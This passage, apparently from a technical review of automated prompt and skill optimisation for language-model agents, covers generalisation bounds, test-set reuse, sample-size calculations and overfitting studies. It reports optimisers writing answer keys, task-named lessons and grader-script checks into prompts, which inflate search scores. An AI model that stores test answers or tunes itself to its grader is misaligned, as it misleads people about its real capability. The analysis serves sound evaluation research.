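Another approach is to bound the error for every scaffold that could be written, so that it no longer matters how the proposer found the one it returned. This needs a code, chosen before seeing the data, that assigns each possible scaffold a description of $\ell$ bits, with no description forming the start of another. The term $\ln K$ then becomes $\ell \ln 2$:

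$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ell \ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a code that treats them all alike, each token takes about 17 bits. A ten-token rule would need about 6,000 tasks to bring the bound down to 10 points. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves a similar type of bound for all prompts up to a given length. If there are many more examples than tokens in the prompt, performance on the examples carries over to new ones. The paper also shows that the bound is tight in its dependence on prompt length and number of examples.

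A better code gives short descriptions to plausible text. PAC-Bayes bounds formalize this idea with a prior, a probability distribution over prompts chosen before seeing the data. For a single chosen prompt, the penalty is the negative logarithm of its prior probability. If a language model supplies the prior, the penalty is small for an ordinary instruction and large for a list of odd details about particular workbooks.

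Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, let the prior depend on part of the data. Their theorem assumes $n$ independent examples from one distribution and a loss with limited variation. The prior may use only $m$ of the examples, and the expected gap between the observed and true loss is then at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}{n-m}},$$

where KL measures how far the distribution $Q$ over tuned prompts is from the prior $P$. For a set of several tuned prompts, a second part of the theorem guarantees a small gap only for at least one of them.

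Madras and colleagues tested the approach on a hate-speech dataset with 150 to 300 examples, using a related bound with explicit constants. The tightest bound was for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", with a prior that a person had written to describe the task. It guaranteed an error of at most 46.8%, and the measured test error was 11.2%. A longer prompt tuned only for accuracy had the lowest training error, 8.7%, but its bound was above 100% and its test error was 14.1%. Given their uncertainty, the test errors are too close to show that the shorter prompt is better. They say that 46.8% may be too high to be useful, although many bounds in deep learning exceed 100% and so guarantee nothing.

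Scaffolds are much longer than four words, and BudgetAPO's prompts have a median length of 204. Even if each word lowered the prompt's log-probability under a language model by only one unit, which is generous, a standard PAC-Bayes bound would need more than 10,000 tasks to guarantee a gap below 10 points. These bounds help explain why short general rules are safer, but a developer with 50 tasks can't use them to certify a scaffold. A loose bound is also not evidence that a long scaffold has overfitted.

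Shen, Li and Zhang (2026), in *SkillOpt-Lite*, apply learning theory directly to skills. *SkillOpt-Lite* is a simplified version of SkillOpt in which a coding agent reads the traces as files. For training without a validation set, they state a bound with a stability term, which measures how much the tuned skill's performance changes when one task is left out of the training data. A skill with a rule for every failed task would have a large stability term. They then state that a separate validation set of $m$ tasks removes this term and leaves an error of order

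$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The printed bound holds for one skill that is scored on the validation set only after tuning ends. But the loop scores many candidates on the same validation set and builds on those it accepts, and the bound has no term for the number of candidates. Shen and colleagues insist that the validation tasks be independent of the training tasks, but it is also necessary to count how often the loop uses them.

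The difference matters most for small validation sets. Two of the six benchmarks originally had only 10 to 20 validation tasks. With 20 tasks, the formula for fixed candidates gives 30 points for one candidate and 39 for ten. Shen and colleagues noticed the instability and moved some test tasks into the validation sets for those two benchmarks.

### Why image benchmarks survived years of reuse

Long-used public benchmarks offer a way to check whether reusing a test set makes it useless. Researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same test sets for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new ones for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* The team followed the original procedures for collecting and labelling images as closely as they could, and produced 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

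Every classifier did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder and that test-set reuse is an unlikely cause of the drop. If reuse were the cause, later models, which had more chance to adapt to the old test sets, should have lost more of their advantage on the new ones. Instead, their advantage grew. Accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old ImageNet images and 28.2 on the new ones between AlexNet, an early model, and the best model in the study. Across all models, one extra point on the old set went with 1.11 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.69 on the new CIFAR-10 set, and the ranking hardly changed. Harder images also leave more room for gains, so these figures could still hide a little overfitting, but not enough to erase the later models' gains.

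Contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, provide a similar test. Entrants see their scores on a public part of the test data during a contest, and a private part decides the final ranking. *The Ladder* (2015) examined a contest on photo quality with 1,785 valid submissions, 3,600 public samples and 8,400 private ones. Among the 50 leading submissions, losses were slightly higher on the public part than on the private part, the opposite of what overfitting to the public part would cause.

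Some contests do show overfitting. In a contest to detect the Higgs boson, the team that led the public ranking fell to eighth in the private one. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had adjusted parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark that tests agents on Kaggle contests, reports that submissions sometimes overfit the public rankings, so it uses the private ones.

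Test set size explains part of the good record. With 10,000 test images, the bound for a million fixed candidates is 3 points, compared with 42 for 50 tasks. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) adds that classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, so a high score by luck is much less likely among a thousand similar models than among a thousand unrelated ones. It also reviews earlier explanations: researchers mostly check whether they have beaten the previous best and ignore failed attempts, their choices may follow natural patterns that limit adaptation, and having many classes seems to help.

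Some of this applies to scaffolds. Candidates are often small edits of one another, and Hu and Tang's measurements show that their scores share much of the same noise. Also, a validation set whose tasks stay hidden from the proposer resembles a public leaderboard, because the loop mainly checks whether each candidate beats the best so far.

The search set is different because the proposer reads its tasks. Open-ended answers are hard to guess from scores alone, just as having many classes makes guessing harder, but this protection disappears once a trace contains the expected answer. There is also no particular reason to expect a language model that reads every failure to adapt as slowly as a research community. The leading Higgs team, which tuned semi-automatically against one number, probably resembles an optimiser more than the typical Kaggle entrant does. The good record of image benchmarks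 is therefore some reason to trust a large validation set, but not a search score.

### Search scores against fresh tasks

Liu and colleagues tested whether BudgetAPO's search scores predicted performance on new tasks. For each of 35 combinations of model and benchmark, they took one search and scored up to 12 of its top prompts on 40 new tasks, along with the starting prompt and the prompt the search returned. The median rank correlation between the search scores and the new scores was +0.20, so a prompt's rank in the search was a poor guide to its rank on new tasks. The returned prompt beat the average of its pool by a median of 1.7 points, and scored above that average in 24 of the 35 cases.

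The paper takes this as evidence that the chosen prompt keeps its advantage, which is true on average, but the advantage is small. The true relation may be stronger than +0.20, because scores on 40 fresh tasks are also noisy and keeping mainly the top prompts narrows the differences between them.

A search can produce a useful gain even when its scores rank the candidates poorly. One BudgetAPO search on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, based all its decisions on ten tasks. The score on those ten rose from 46.9% to 71.4%, and the score on held-out tasks rose from 50.6% to 68.9%. Retention is therefore −6.2 points, but 18.3 of the 24.5 points gained carried over. The final prompt mostly tells the model to give a short answer in the exact words of the text, which suits the way the benchmark scores every question. Ten tasks can be enough to find an edit with an effect this large.

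Small development sets are not enough to separate edits with small effects. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tuned the prompts of a panel of three GPT-5.5 agents that judge whether evidence supports a claim. The untuned panel got 15 of 24 development examples right. Two tuned versions, produced by editing the agents' prompts in different orders, both got 16 right (66.7%). On 120 held-out examples, the untuned panel scored 53.33%, one tuned version scored 59.17%, and the other scored 50.83%. One version had gained almost 6 points and the other had lost 2.5, even though their development scores were the same.

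Even the 6-point gain is uncertain. The better version fixed seven held-out examples and broke none, which by itself gives a p-value of 0.016. But Ji compared seven tuned versions on that held-out set, so the best result is also subject to selection bias, and correcting for this raises the p-value to about 0.11. Repeated tests of the untuned panel also differed by about 3.3 points. A second set of 120 examples showed an encouraging 5-point gain, but Ji still calls the result exploratory.

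### How many test tasks a gain requires

A developer can work out in advance how large a test set has to be. The starting scaffold and the tuned one should run on the same tasks, so that easy and hard tasks affect both equally. For each task, let $D$ be 1 if only the tuned scaffold passes, −1 if only the starting one does, and 0 if they agree. The gain $\Delta$ is the mean of $D$. If the outcome changes on a share $q$ of the tasks, then $D^2$ has mean $q$, and the variance of $D$ is

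$$q - \Delta^2.$$

The standard error of the measured gain on $n$ tasks is therefore $\sqrt{(q-\Delta^2)/n}$. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires a result 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true gain has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Setting $\Delta$ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2.80^2\,(q-\Delta^2)}{\Delta^2}.$$

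If 20% of the tasks change outcome between two scaffolds, detecting a gain of 5 points takes about 620 tasks, and detecting a gain of 10 points takes about 150. Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. Without pairing, detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take nearly 1,500 tasks for each scaffold.

| Tasks that change outcome | Test tasks for a 5-point gain | Test tasks for a 10-point gain |
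|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | 70 |
| 20% | 620 | 150 |
| 40% | 1,250 | 310 |

Two scaffolds can realistically get different results on 20% of tasks even when the edit between them does very little. The workbook agent has an even chance of answering 20 of its 50 questions correctly, so two runs of it will differ on about half of those 20, or 20% of the whole set. Repeated runs reduce this noise. If all the variation came from it and the gain were the same on every task, four runs of each scaffold on about 160 tasks would be as precise as one run of each on 620. The total number of runs would be about the same, so repeating runs helps when tasks are scarcer than computation.

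Measured errors are similar in size to those the formula predicts. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used. This removed the average bias from the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. The formula gives a standard error of 5.6 points for 64 tasks when 20% change outcome. Liu and colleagues compared prompts from different optimisers on the same tasks and found a typical standard error of 2.1 points with 200 tasks and 1.0 with 731 to 1,000. A difference of about 6 points would therefore be detectable with 200 tasks, and about 3 points with 731 to 1,000.

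Many published test sets are too small to reliably detect the gains they are meant to measure. If 20% of outcomes change, the 40 spreadsheet tasks that Piao and colleagues used for testing can reliably detect only gains of about 18 points or more, and Ji's 120 examples only gains of about 11 points or more. The 450 held-out tasks in the HarnessCompass experiment can detect gains of about 6 points or more, which is enough for its reported gain of 8.8.

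## Prompts that store the details of their training tasks

Selection bias can inflate a search score even if every rule in the scaffold is sound, but the rules themselves can also be at fault. A proposer that reads traces can add facts from them about the search set to the prompt, along with advice on how to work. Anyone can see this kind of overfitting by reading the prompt, though it is harder to determine how much the stored details affect the score.

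### From a failed run to an instruction

Reflective optimisers such as GEPA ask a language model to explain why a run failed and then rewrite the prompt to prevent that failure. After the workbook agent failed on the Lyon question, the language model could add to the prompt either a general method for spotting subtotals or just the fact that row 48 is a subtotal.

The fact is easier to write than the method, because the diagnosis already contains the fact, while the method requires a guess about workbooks the proposer has never seen. The fact is also more certain to raise the next score, because the loop will reuse the question about Lyon and a plain average over tasks doesn't penalize a longer prompt.

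Hiding the details from the proposer would prevent this, but it would also remove most of the benefit. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, compared nine ways of choosing the proposer's evidence on five datasets, with the small model Qwen3.5-9B as both executor and proposer. Prompts written from failed examples gained an average of 8.0 points on the test sets, while those written without examples gained 1.4. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, found that written feedback matters too. They tuned an agent that searches news articles and writes reports with citations, using a grader that comments on each aspect of the citations. Tuning with these comments raised held-out reward by an average of 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1, while tuning with a single number in their place lowered it by an average of 0.021. They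 ran each version only twice.

Tuning on a small search set can also lower test scores. In *MAGE* (2026), prompts that GEPA tuned on 30 examples scored 34.0% on a 50-question test set, while the starting prompt scored 62.4%. The experiment used five random seeds. The paper calls the drop severe overfitting, but a low test score alone doesn't show that tuning had first improved performance on the 30 examples. A rewritten prompt can also lose many points by disrupting the answer format.

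### Named lessons on Terminal-Bench

In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) studied what happens when an optimiser works on the same agent twice. They compared GEPA, Meta-Harness and RELAI-VCL ("Verifiable Continual Learning") on hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The authors all work for RELAI.ai, the company behind RELAI-VCL, though they have released the tuned agents from all three methods for others to inspect.

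Each optimiser started from the same agent, with GPT-5.5 as executor. In Phase 1 it had 200 runs to tune the agent on 12 tasks. The tuned agent was then scored on those 12 tasks and, without further tuning, on a pool of 22 that added 10 new ones. In Phase 2 each optimiser had another 200 runs to tune its own Phase 1 agent further on all 22 tasks, and the final score came from the same 22. The tasks were divided by time limit, with 15 minutes for each of the first 12 and 30 minutes for each of the other 10. The benchmark's remaining eight hard tasks, which allow an hour or more, were left out.

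GEPA could edit only the system prompt, which grew from 5 lines to 103 after Phase 1 and 195 after Phase 2. Besides a general checklist, the Phase 1 prompt has three lessons, each named after a training task. The lesson on setting up a web server starts with the usable advice to read the script that will check the work, then names the file the server should return and the folder where it usually belongs. The other two describe the behaviour that two PyTorch exercises expect. Phase 2 kept all three lessons and added two more. One lists phrases that a statistics program must print, and the other gives the exact start-up message and image size for a version of the game Doom.

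The other two optimisers stored no task names or expected outputs. In Phase 1, Meta-Harness improved the code that detects when a command has finished and added tolerance for malformed tool calls. RELAI-VCL added a classifier that separates coding tasks from operational ones, and checks that run before the agent can declare a task complete.

The paper reports percentages. Since each agent ran twice on every task, they convert into whole numbers of successful runs:

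| Method | 12 tuned tasks, after Phase 1 | All 22 tasks, after Phase 1 | 10 new tasks alone, after Phase 1 | All 22 tasks, after Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 15 of 24 (62.5%) | 25 of 44 (56.8%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 25 of 44 (56.8%) |
| GEPA | 17 of 24 (70.8%) | 24 of 44 (54.5%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 32 of 44 (72.7%) |
| Meta-Harness | 16 of 24 (66.7%) | 30 of 44 (68.2%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 26 of 44 (59.1%) |
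| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 (79.2%) | 32 of 44 (72.7%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 34 of 44 (77.3%) |

The figures for the new tasks are the second column minus the first. This assumes that the 44 runs include the original 24, which is consistent with the 65% that Wang and colleagues report for RELAI-VCL on the new tasks.

They conclude that GEPA overfitted because its agent "transfers below baseline". On the pool of 22 tasks, the difference is one run in 44, which repeating the evaluation could easily reverse. The pool is also a poor test because GEPA had tuned on more than half of its tasks. On the 10 new tasks, GEPA's agent passed three fewer runs than the starting agent. Its search gain is 8.3 points and its held-out gain is −15 points, so retention (the held-out gain minus the search gain) is about −23 points. With 20 runs per agent, the standard error of the held-out gain is also about 15 points,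 so what looks like severe overfitting could be noise. The evidence that GEPA stored task details, which comes from the named lessons in the prompt, is much firmer than the evidence from the scores that those details did harm.

The ranking also changes on the new tasks. Meta-Harness passed one more run than RELAI-VCL on the tasks neither had seen, although the paper credits RELAI-VCL with the strongest transfer. No unseen tasks remain after Phase 2, so the last column contains only search scores. GEPA's recovery to 72.7% is what one would expect from a prompt that contains lessons on individual tasks. The paper also averages the three scores into a "lifelong" pass rate: 76.4% for RELAI-VCL, 66.0% for GEPA, 64.6% for Meta-Harness and 58.7% for the starting agent. Only about 15% of that average comes from tasks that an optimiser had not yet tuned on.

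Meta-Harness fell from 30 successful runs to 26 in Phase 2. According to the authors, every candidate from that phase did worse than the agent it started from. A loop that could return its starting agent would have kept its success rate near 68%, so the fall came more from how the loop chose its result than from overfitting.

### Rejecting edits that break solved tasks

Wang and colleagues attribute RELAI-VCL's results to its no-regression rule, which rejects an edit that improves the targeted tasks but makes the agent worse at tasks it could already solve. A loop that compares average scores can accept an edit that fixes three tasks and breaks two. They also suggest, more tentatively, that the rule filters out narrow shortcuts, because an edit that helps one task without hurting any other is more likely to address something fundamental.

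That second effect is doubtful, because an instruction to ignore row 48 in the Lyon workbook doesn't break any question about another workbook and so would pass the rule. GEPA's named lessons might well have passed too. The rule is better suited to catching edits that are too broad, such as an instruction to ignore the last row of every sheet.

Noise between runs makes the rule difficult to apply. Suppose an agent solves each of eight tasks with probability 0.9. If the loop runs each task once, an edit that has no effect will seem to break at least one of them 57% of the time. Running each task several times would reduce these false alarms but use up more of the 200 runs.

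The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the rule, because the methods differ in other ways. RELAI-VCL could edit prompts, tools, workflows, memory and code, while GEPA could edit only the prompt and Meta-Harness only code. Running RELAI-VCL without the rule would have been more informative. Some of RELAI-VCL's edits may also be specific to the benchmark. The checks before completion look for the scripts that will grade the task, which could help throughout Terminal-Bench but seldom in a job without such scripts.

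Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, tested a milder form of regression control. Their optimiser tells the proposer which examples the last edit fixed and which it broke, but doesn't reject harmful edits. They ran it five times with this report and five times without it on a legal task, deciding whether a statement counts as hearsay. The report reduced the number of training examples that changed outcome from 5.2 to 3.1 per round. Test accuracy still fell by about the same amount, 5.3 points with the report and 5.7 without. In this small experiment, at least, fewer regressions on the training examples did not make the prompt generalise better.

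### Narrow prompts on shifted tasks

All these comparisons use held-out tasks to expose narrow rules, but Fu and colleagues warn that held-out tasks from the same source may miss such rules. To test this, they tuned prompts on two kinds of puzzle with three objects, then tried the prompts on new three-object puzzles and on versions with five and seven objects. The puzzles were Logical Deduction, in which the model puts objects in order from a list of clues, and Tracking Shuffled Objects, in which it follows objects through a series of swaps.

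They measure the problem with a quantity they call representational inefficiency,

$$\mathcal{I}(p) = |p|\,\bigl(1-\bar{s}(p)\bigr),$$

where $|p|$ is the length of prompt $p$ in tokens and $\bar{s}(p)$ is the average scope of its rules, meaning how relevant a rule is, on average, across the possible inputs. Suppose the workbook agent's prompt has 100 tokens and four rules, each relevant to 80% of the questions. Its inefficiency is 20. If the proposer adds two 50-token notes on single workbooks, each relevant to 5% of the questions, the average scope falls to 0.55 and the inefficiency rises to 90.

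Their method, TextReg, treats this quantity as a penalty to add to the training loss, but never calculates it because nobody knows the scope of a rule in advance. It relies on GPT-4o's judgement instead. Before each rewrite, GPT-4o sorts the proposed corrections into general rules, patches for single cases and changes of style, and keeps only the general rules. It uses a running list of accepted rules to help with the sorting, since a correction that keeps coming up is more likely to be general. After the rewrite, GPT-4o compares the new prompt with the old one. TextReg then adds instructions to the next rewrite to shorten the prompt if it has grown by more than 20%, and to broaden its rules if they have become narrower. When these instructions conflict with a correction the task needs, the correction takes priority.

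The table compares TextReg with TextGrad, an earlier optimiser that uses written criticism to rewrite prompts but has no such controls. The figures for five and seven objects are averages over four small models.

| Puzzle and prompt | 3 objects, new puzzles | 5 objects | 7 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical Deduction, untuned | 91.0% | 55.2% | 49.3% |
| Logical Deduction, TextGrad | 92.2% | 49.8% | 46.1% |
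| Logical Deduction, TextReg | 91.5% | 56.9% | 51.5% |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects, untuned | 84.5% | 56.5% | 52.0% |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects, TextGrad | 89.8% | 59.4% | 57.7% |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects, TextReg | 86.0% | 68.4% | 64.1% |

Fu and colleagues' prediction holds for TextGrad on only one of the two puzzle types. On Logical Deduction, TextGrad's prompts improved scores slightly on new three-object puzzles but lowered them by 3 to 5 points on the larger ones. On Tracking Shuffled Objects, the prompts improved scores at every size.

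Even there, harder puzzles may be only part of the explanation. The three-object scores come from Qwen2.5-7B, which ran the prompts during tuning, while the other scores come from models that did not. With five objects, TextGrad's prompts scored about 10 points below the untuned prompt on two of those models and almost the same on the other two. If puzzle size were the only problem, the loss should not depend so much on the model.

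TextReg scored 5.4 to 9.0 points higher than TextGrad on the larger puzzles, but about two points lower on the three-object ones. Its extra judgements required more model calls, 174 per tuning run compared with TextGrad's 84. When TextGrad had 180 calls, TextReg's lead fell to between 0.5 and 5.4 points.

Shorter prompts explain only part of TextReg's advantage. Over 12 steps, TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 tokens to 351, while TextReg's grew to 160. Another optimiser, REVOLVE, ended with an even shorter prompt of 131 tokens but was less accurate than TextReg on seven objects. Adding a plain length penalty to TextGrad closed only about a third of its gap with TextReg. All this evidence comes from questions that a model answers in one turn, and the paper leaves agent instructions to future work.

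### An answer key that earned no reward

The prompts in the deep-research experiment store far more detail. Lumer and colleagues used GEPA to tune two prompts, one for the agent that plans the report and one for the agent that searches. The prompts grew from a combined 1,069 words to 3,611. Nearly half of the final text is an answer key that lists training questions with their answers and the addresses of the sources.

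The split prevents this key from helping on the test, because questions based on the same article are all in the same set and no topic appears in more than one. The search set and the validation set each have 24 tasks on 12 topics, and the test set has 500 tasks on 254. The reward is zero if the report's answer is wrong. Otherwise it depends mainly on whether the cited pages exist, are relevant and support the claims.

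The tuned prompts raised the reward from 0.672 to 0.874 on the validation set and from 0.702 to 0.781 on the test set. The test gain of 0.079 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.107. Two further searches with different random seeds gained 0.130 and 0.112 on the test set. The test gain is real, but in the first search it was less than half the validation gain of 0.202.

Lumer and colleagues conclude that the answer key did not increase the reward, and they attribute the smaller test gain to selecting prompts with few validation tasks and a noisy judge. To test the key's effect, they scored both versions of the prompts again on the 24 training questions. The gain was 0.090, hardly more than on the test set. On new questions about the same topics, the tuned prompts gained 0.071 where the key covered the topic and 0.154 where it didn't. The data split also supports their conclusion, because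 a key to the training questions could hardly help on validation questions about other topics.

Selection bias is also about large enough to explain the gap between the winner's validation and test scores. The rewards of individual test tasks have a standard deviation of 0.28, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.058. The best of seven equally good candidates with independent scores would score about 0.08 too high. The winner scored 0.093 higher on the validation set than on the test set. The starting prompts happened to score 0.030 lower on the validation set, which accounts for the rest of the gap. The authors did not try a larger validation set, so their explanation is untested.

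The key could help only a little even on the training questions, because the agent already answered about 92% of them correctly before tuning, and most of the lost reward came from citations that did not support their claims. General rules in the same prompts address that weakness by telling the agent to put the answer first, attach one citation to each claim, and check that the cited page supports it. With a weaker starting agent and a benchmark that rewards only the final answer, the same key could raise the score on the search set a lot.

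The key may also help on held-out tasks. Reward on 100 of them fell by 0.036 when the key and two examples that contained answers were removed. The confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.021 to a loss of 0.096, so the key and examples could have been useless or moderately helpful.

### When the test items are the feedback

Mitra and Mahmud also used an earlier version of their optimiser to tune a prompt for the hearsay task over two rounds. With 30 training items as feedback, the optimiser raised the number of correct test answers from 44 of 64 to 47 (73.4%). When it also received the 64 test items as feedback, so that nothing was held out, the number rose to 61 (95.3%).

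The second figure is a search score. It shows how large a search gain can become when the proposer reads the items it will be scored on, but not how much of that gain is memorised. The proposer also had many more examples to learn from, so some of the 14 extra correct answers may reflect a better account of hearsay law. Only a fresh set of items could separate memorisation from better legal reasoning. The result comes from one tuning run per condition and is excluded from the paper's main analysis.

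In the main experiments, the proposer may not reuse the scenario of any item it has seen, even with the names changed. This rule seems to prevent verbatim copying. Of 19 final prompts, 16 share no sequence of eight words with the benchmark, and the other three share only a stock phrase or an answer template. Across 17 runs that changed the prompt, accuracy still rose less on the new items in the test set (5.2 points) than on the validation set (7.9 points). The proposer sees the validation items in these experiments, so the difference could come from rules that fit those items too closely or from selection bias.

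### Why the results differ

How much a prompt grows during tuning doesn't predict whether its held-out score will improve. GEPA's prompts grew many times over on Terminal-Bench and more than tripled in the deep-research experiment, but held-out scores fell in one and rose in the other. A prompt that has grown this much is still worth reading carefully.

Task-specific details in a prompt don't determine whether it helps on new tasks either. A lesson about one web server and an answer key are about equally useless on a new topic. But the deep-research prompts, which contained an answer key, also had general rules aimed at the agent's main weakness, and those rules could have produced the gain. GEPA's Terminal-Bench prompt had a general checklist, but there is no sign that it helped on the new tasks.

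The number of tasks affects both what the optimiser learns and how precisely the results can be measured. With 12 search tasks and 200 runs, an optimiser meets each task many times, so it has many chances to write lessons about individual tasks. The 10 new tasks were too few to measure the effect of those lessons precisely. In the deep-research study, 500 test tasks were enough to establish a gain of 8 points, which the 24 validation tasks were too few to predict.

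The split between training and test tasks determines which stored details can raise the reported score. If the test items also provide the feedback, every stored answer can raise it. On the pool of 22 Terminal-Bench tasks, lessons about 12 of them can. A rule that works only for three objects can raise the score on new three-object puzzles. A key to the old topics can't help on a test set with entirely new ones, so the deep-research prompts would have kept their test gain of 0.079 even if the key had worked perfectly on the training questions.

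## Rules and memories that are applied too widely

A stored answer to an old question is usually useless on a new one but rarely harmful, because the agent has no reason to use it. A rule such as "ignore the last row of every sheet" applies to every new workbook, and it produces a wrong total whenever the last row is an ordinary expense. Enough rules like this can make a tuned scaffold perform worse than the original.

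### A rule without its condition

Suppose the workbook agent got the Lyon question wrong because the last row of the sheet was a total and the agent added it to the rows above. The proposer can see from the failed run that leaving out the last row gives the right answer. A correct instruction needs a condition, such as "leave out the last row if its label says it is a total". But the run contains no sheet without a total, so nothing in it prompts the proposer to add the condition.

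The loop's checks catch only some of these rules. If a rule breaks 5% of all tasks, the chance that a validation set of 20 tasks contains none of those tasks is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. Even if the set contains one, the rule can raise the average score by fixing other tasks.

Memory can lead to the same mistake without anyone writing a rule. An agent that keeps records of past runs looks up the ones that resemble its current task and reads them before it starts. If the resemblance is superficial, the agent may repeat steps that made sense only in the old task.

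### How often a skill's gain carries over

The earlier spreadsheet results from Piao and colleagues are part of a larger comparison of six ways to produce a skill. Five of them (SkillGen, Trace2Skill, SkillOpt, EvoSkill and GEPA) revise a skill over several rounds. In the sixth, the model writes a skill once and doesn't revise it. Qwen3-Coder-480B was both executor and proposer throughout. All methods had the same agent, the same split of tasks and at most 20 rounds. Piao and colleagues froze each final skill before testing it.

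The six benchmarks cover spreadsheet editing, bug fixing, clinicians' questions, scientific visualisation, and R programming for clinical trials and for genomics and related fields ("omics"). The two R benchmarks share their search and validation tasks, so each method has one skill for both. The table uses the published scores to sort the 36 results (six methods on six benchmarks) by benchmark.

| Benchmark | Test tasks | Skills with a search gain | Kept all of it | Kept part | Kept none | Test score below no skill |
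|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 40 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| RBioBench Clinical | 17 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| RBioBench Omics | 23 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 40 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 40 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| SciVisAgentBench | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | 21 | 5 | 13 | 3 | 10 |

Of the 21 skills that raised the search score, 16 have negative retention and so count as overfit. Thirteen of those 16 were still worth having because they kept part of their gain. Only two of the 21 made the agent perform worse on the test tasks than it did with no skill.

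The other eight skills that did worse than no skill had not raised the score on the search tasks either, so they were bad skills but don't fit the definition of overfitting. In the most extreme case, the agent scored 15.0% on the search tasks with SkillOpt's skill for the R tasks, compared with 42.5% without a skill.

The losses weren't largest where the test tasks differed most from the search tasks. On HealthBench, whose test tasks covered new medical specialties, all six skills kept at least four fifths of their gain. The worst retention was on SpreadsheetBench, even though its types of operation recur. EvoSkill gained 17.5 points on the search tasks there but only 2.5 on the test tasks.

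These counts are uncertain because, with 17 to 40 test tasks, one task moves a score by 2.5 to 5.9 points, enough to shift several skills from one column to another. The count of 13 may also include skills without over-wide rules, since luck and memorised details can make retention negative too. The evidence for over-wide rules comes from reading the skills. One skill fixed the column names and the output file as if every task had them, and another applied a long checklist with no indication of when it was needed. Piao and colleagues present these as examples and leave a systematic count to future work.

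### Two edits from the same run

Two edits that SkillOpt proposed for the R tasks show that the search score is a poor measure of such rules. In round 2, the proposer added general checks, such as whether all required files exist and whether tables have the expected numbers of rows and columns. The search score rose by 2.5 points and the test score by 10.

By round 9, the skill had an instruction to create summary files when the task required them. The proposer changed it to require a summary file for every task, which raised the search score by 5 points and lowered the test score by 5. A developer who ranked the two edits by search gain would have preferred the one that lowered the test score.

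If the test scores cover all 40 R tasks, the first edit gained one search task and four test tasks, while the second gained two search tasks and lost two test tasks. If 20% of outcomes on those 40 tasks changed between versions, the standard error would be about 7 points, so neither test result is clearly different from zero. The mistake in the second edit is still clear from its text, because the proposer removed a condition that the skill already had.

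### What a judge can see by reading

If a missing condition is visible in a rule's text, a language model might be able to spot the bad rule without running it. Piao and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rate finished skills on five criteria. The most heavily weighted, at 30%, was whether the skill describes a reusable procedure or hard-codes the details of particular tasks. The other four were whether the skill states when its rules apply, whether an agent can act on it, whether it plans for failures without harmful global rules, and whether it is short enough to follow.

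In 108 of 126 pairs of skills from the same benchmark (86%), the skill with the higher rating also had the higher test score. Ten of the other 18 pairs were ties. But the pairs include the paper's own method, described below, which had the best test score on every benchmark. On SpreadsheetBench, the judge also gave this method the top rating, so the 6 pairs that include it are among the 13 of 21 where the ratings agreed with the test scores. In the other 15 pairs, which compare the six existing methods, the ratings agreed with the scores 7 times, about as often as guessing would. The judge was therefore least useful on SpreadsheetBench, where skills lost the most.

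A skill can also have a high test score but poor retention. SkillOpt's spreadsheet skill had the best test score of the existing methods, although it had lost 12.5 of its 25 points. The judge's rankings can help a developer choose between skills, but they don't measure how much each skill has overfitted.

The judge did much worse on single edits. It estimated how likely each of 45 proposed edits was to fix a validation task and how likely it was to break one. The rank correlation between its verdicts and the measured change in test score was 0.39 on SpreadsheetBench and about zero on the R tasks. It predicted that both of the SkillOpt edits above would do harm. The weak correlations are partly due to noisy measurements. One edit usually changes only a few test outcomes, and much of that change is noise, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would have correlated poorly with the measured changes.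 Piao and colleagues conclude that a loop should run each edit before keeping it, which is sensible whether the judge or the noise is the main cause.

### Writing a new skill for each task

The proposed remedy, Generalizable Skill Optimization (GSO), has the loop tune a guide to writing skills, called a metaskill, instead of a skill. The guide's six parts cover reading a task, choosing tools, writing a procedure, checking the result, finding what went wrong and repairing the output. It never refers to a particular file or column.

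When a task arrives, the model reads the guide together with the task's prompt, files and documentation, and writes a skill for that task alone. The workbook agent's skill could safely mention column F and row 48, because the agent will discard the skill after answering the question, so no details of the Lyon workbook can carry over to the next task.

The guide itself improves through a loop. After a failed run, the model decides which of the six parts should have prevented the failure and rewrites only that part. The old and new guides then run on the same validation tasks. If $R$ is the number of tasks the new guide fixes and $B$ the number it breaks, the loop keeps the change only if

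$$R - 2B > 0.$$

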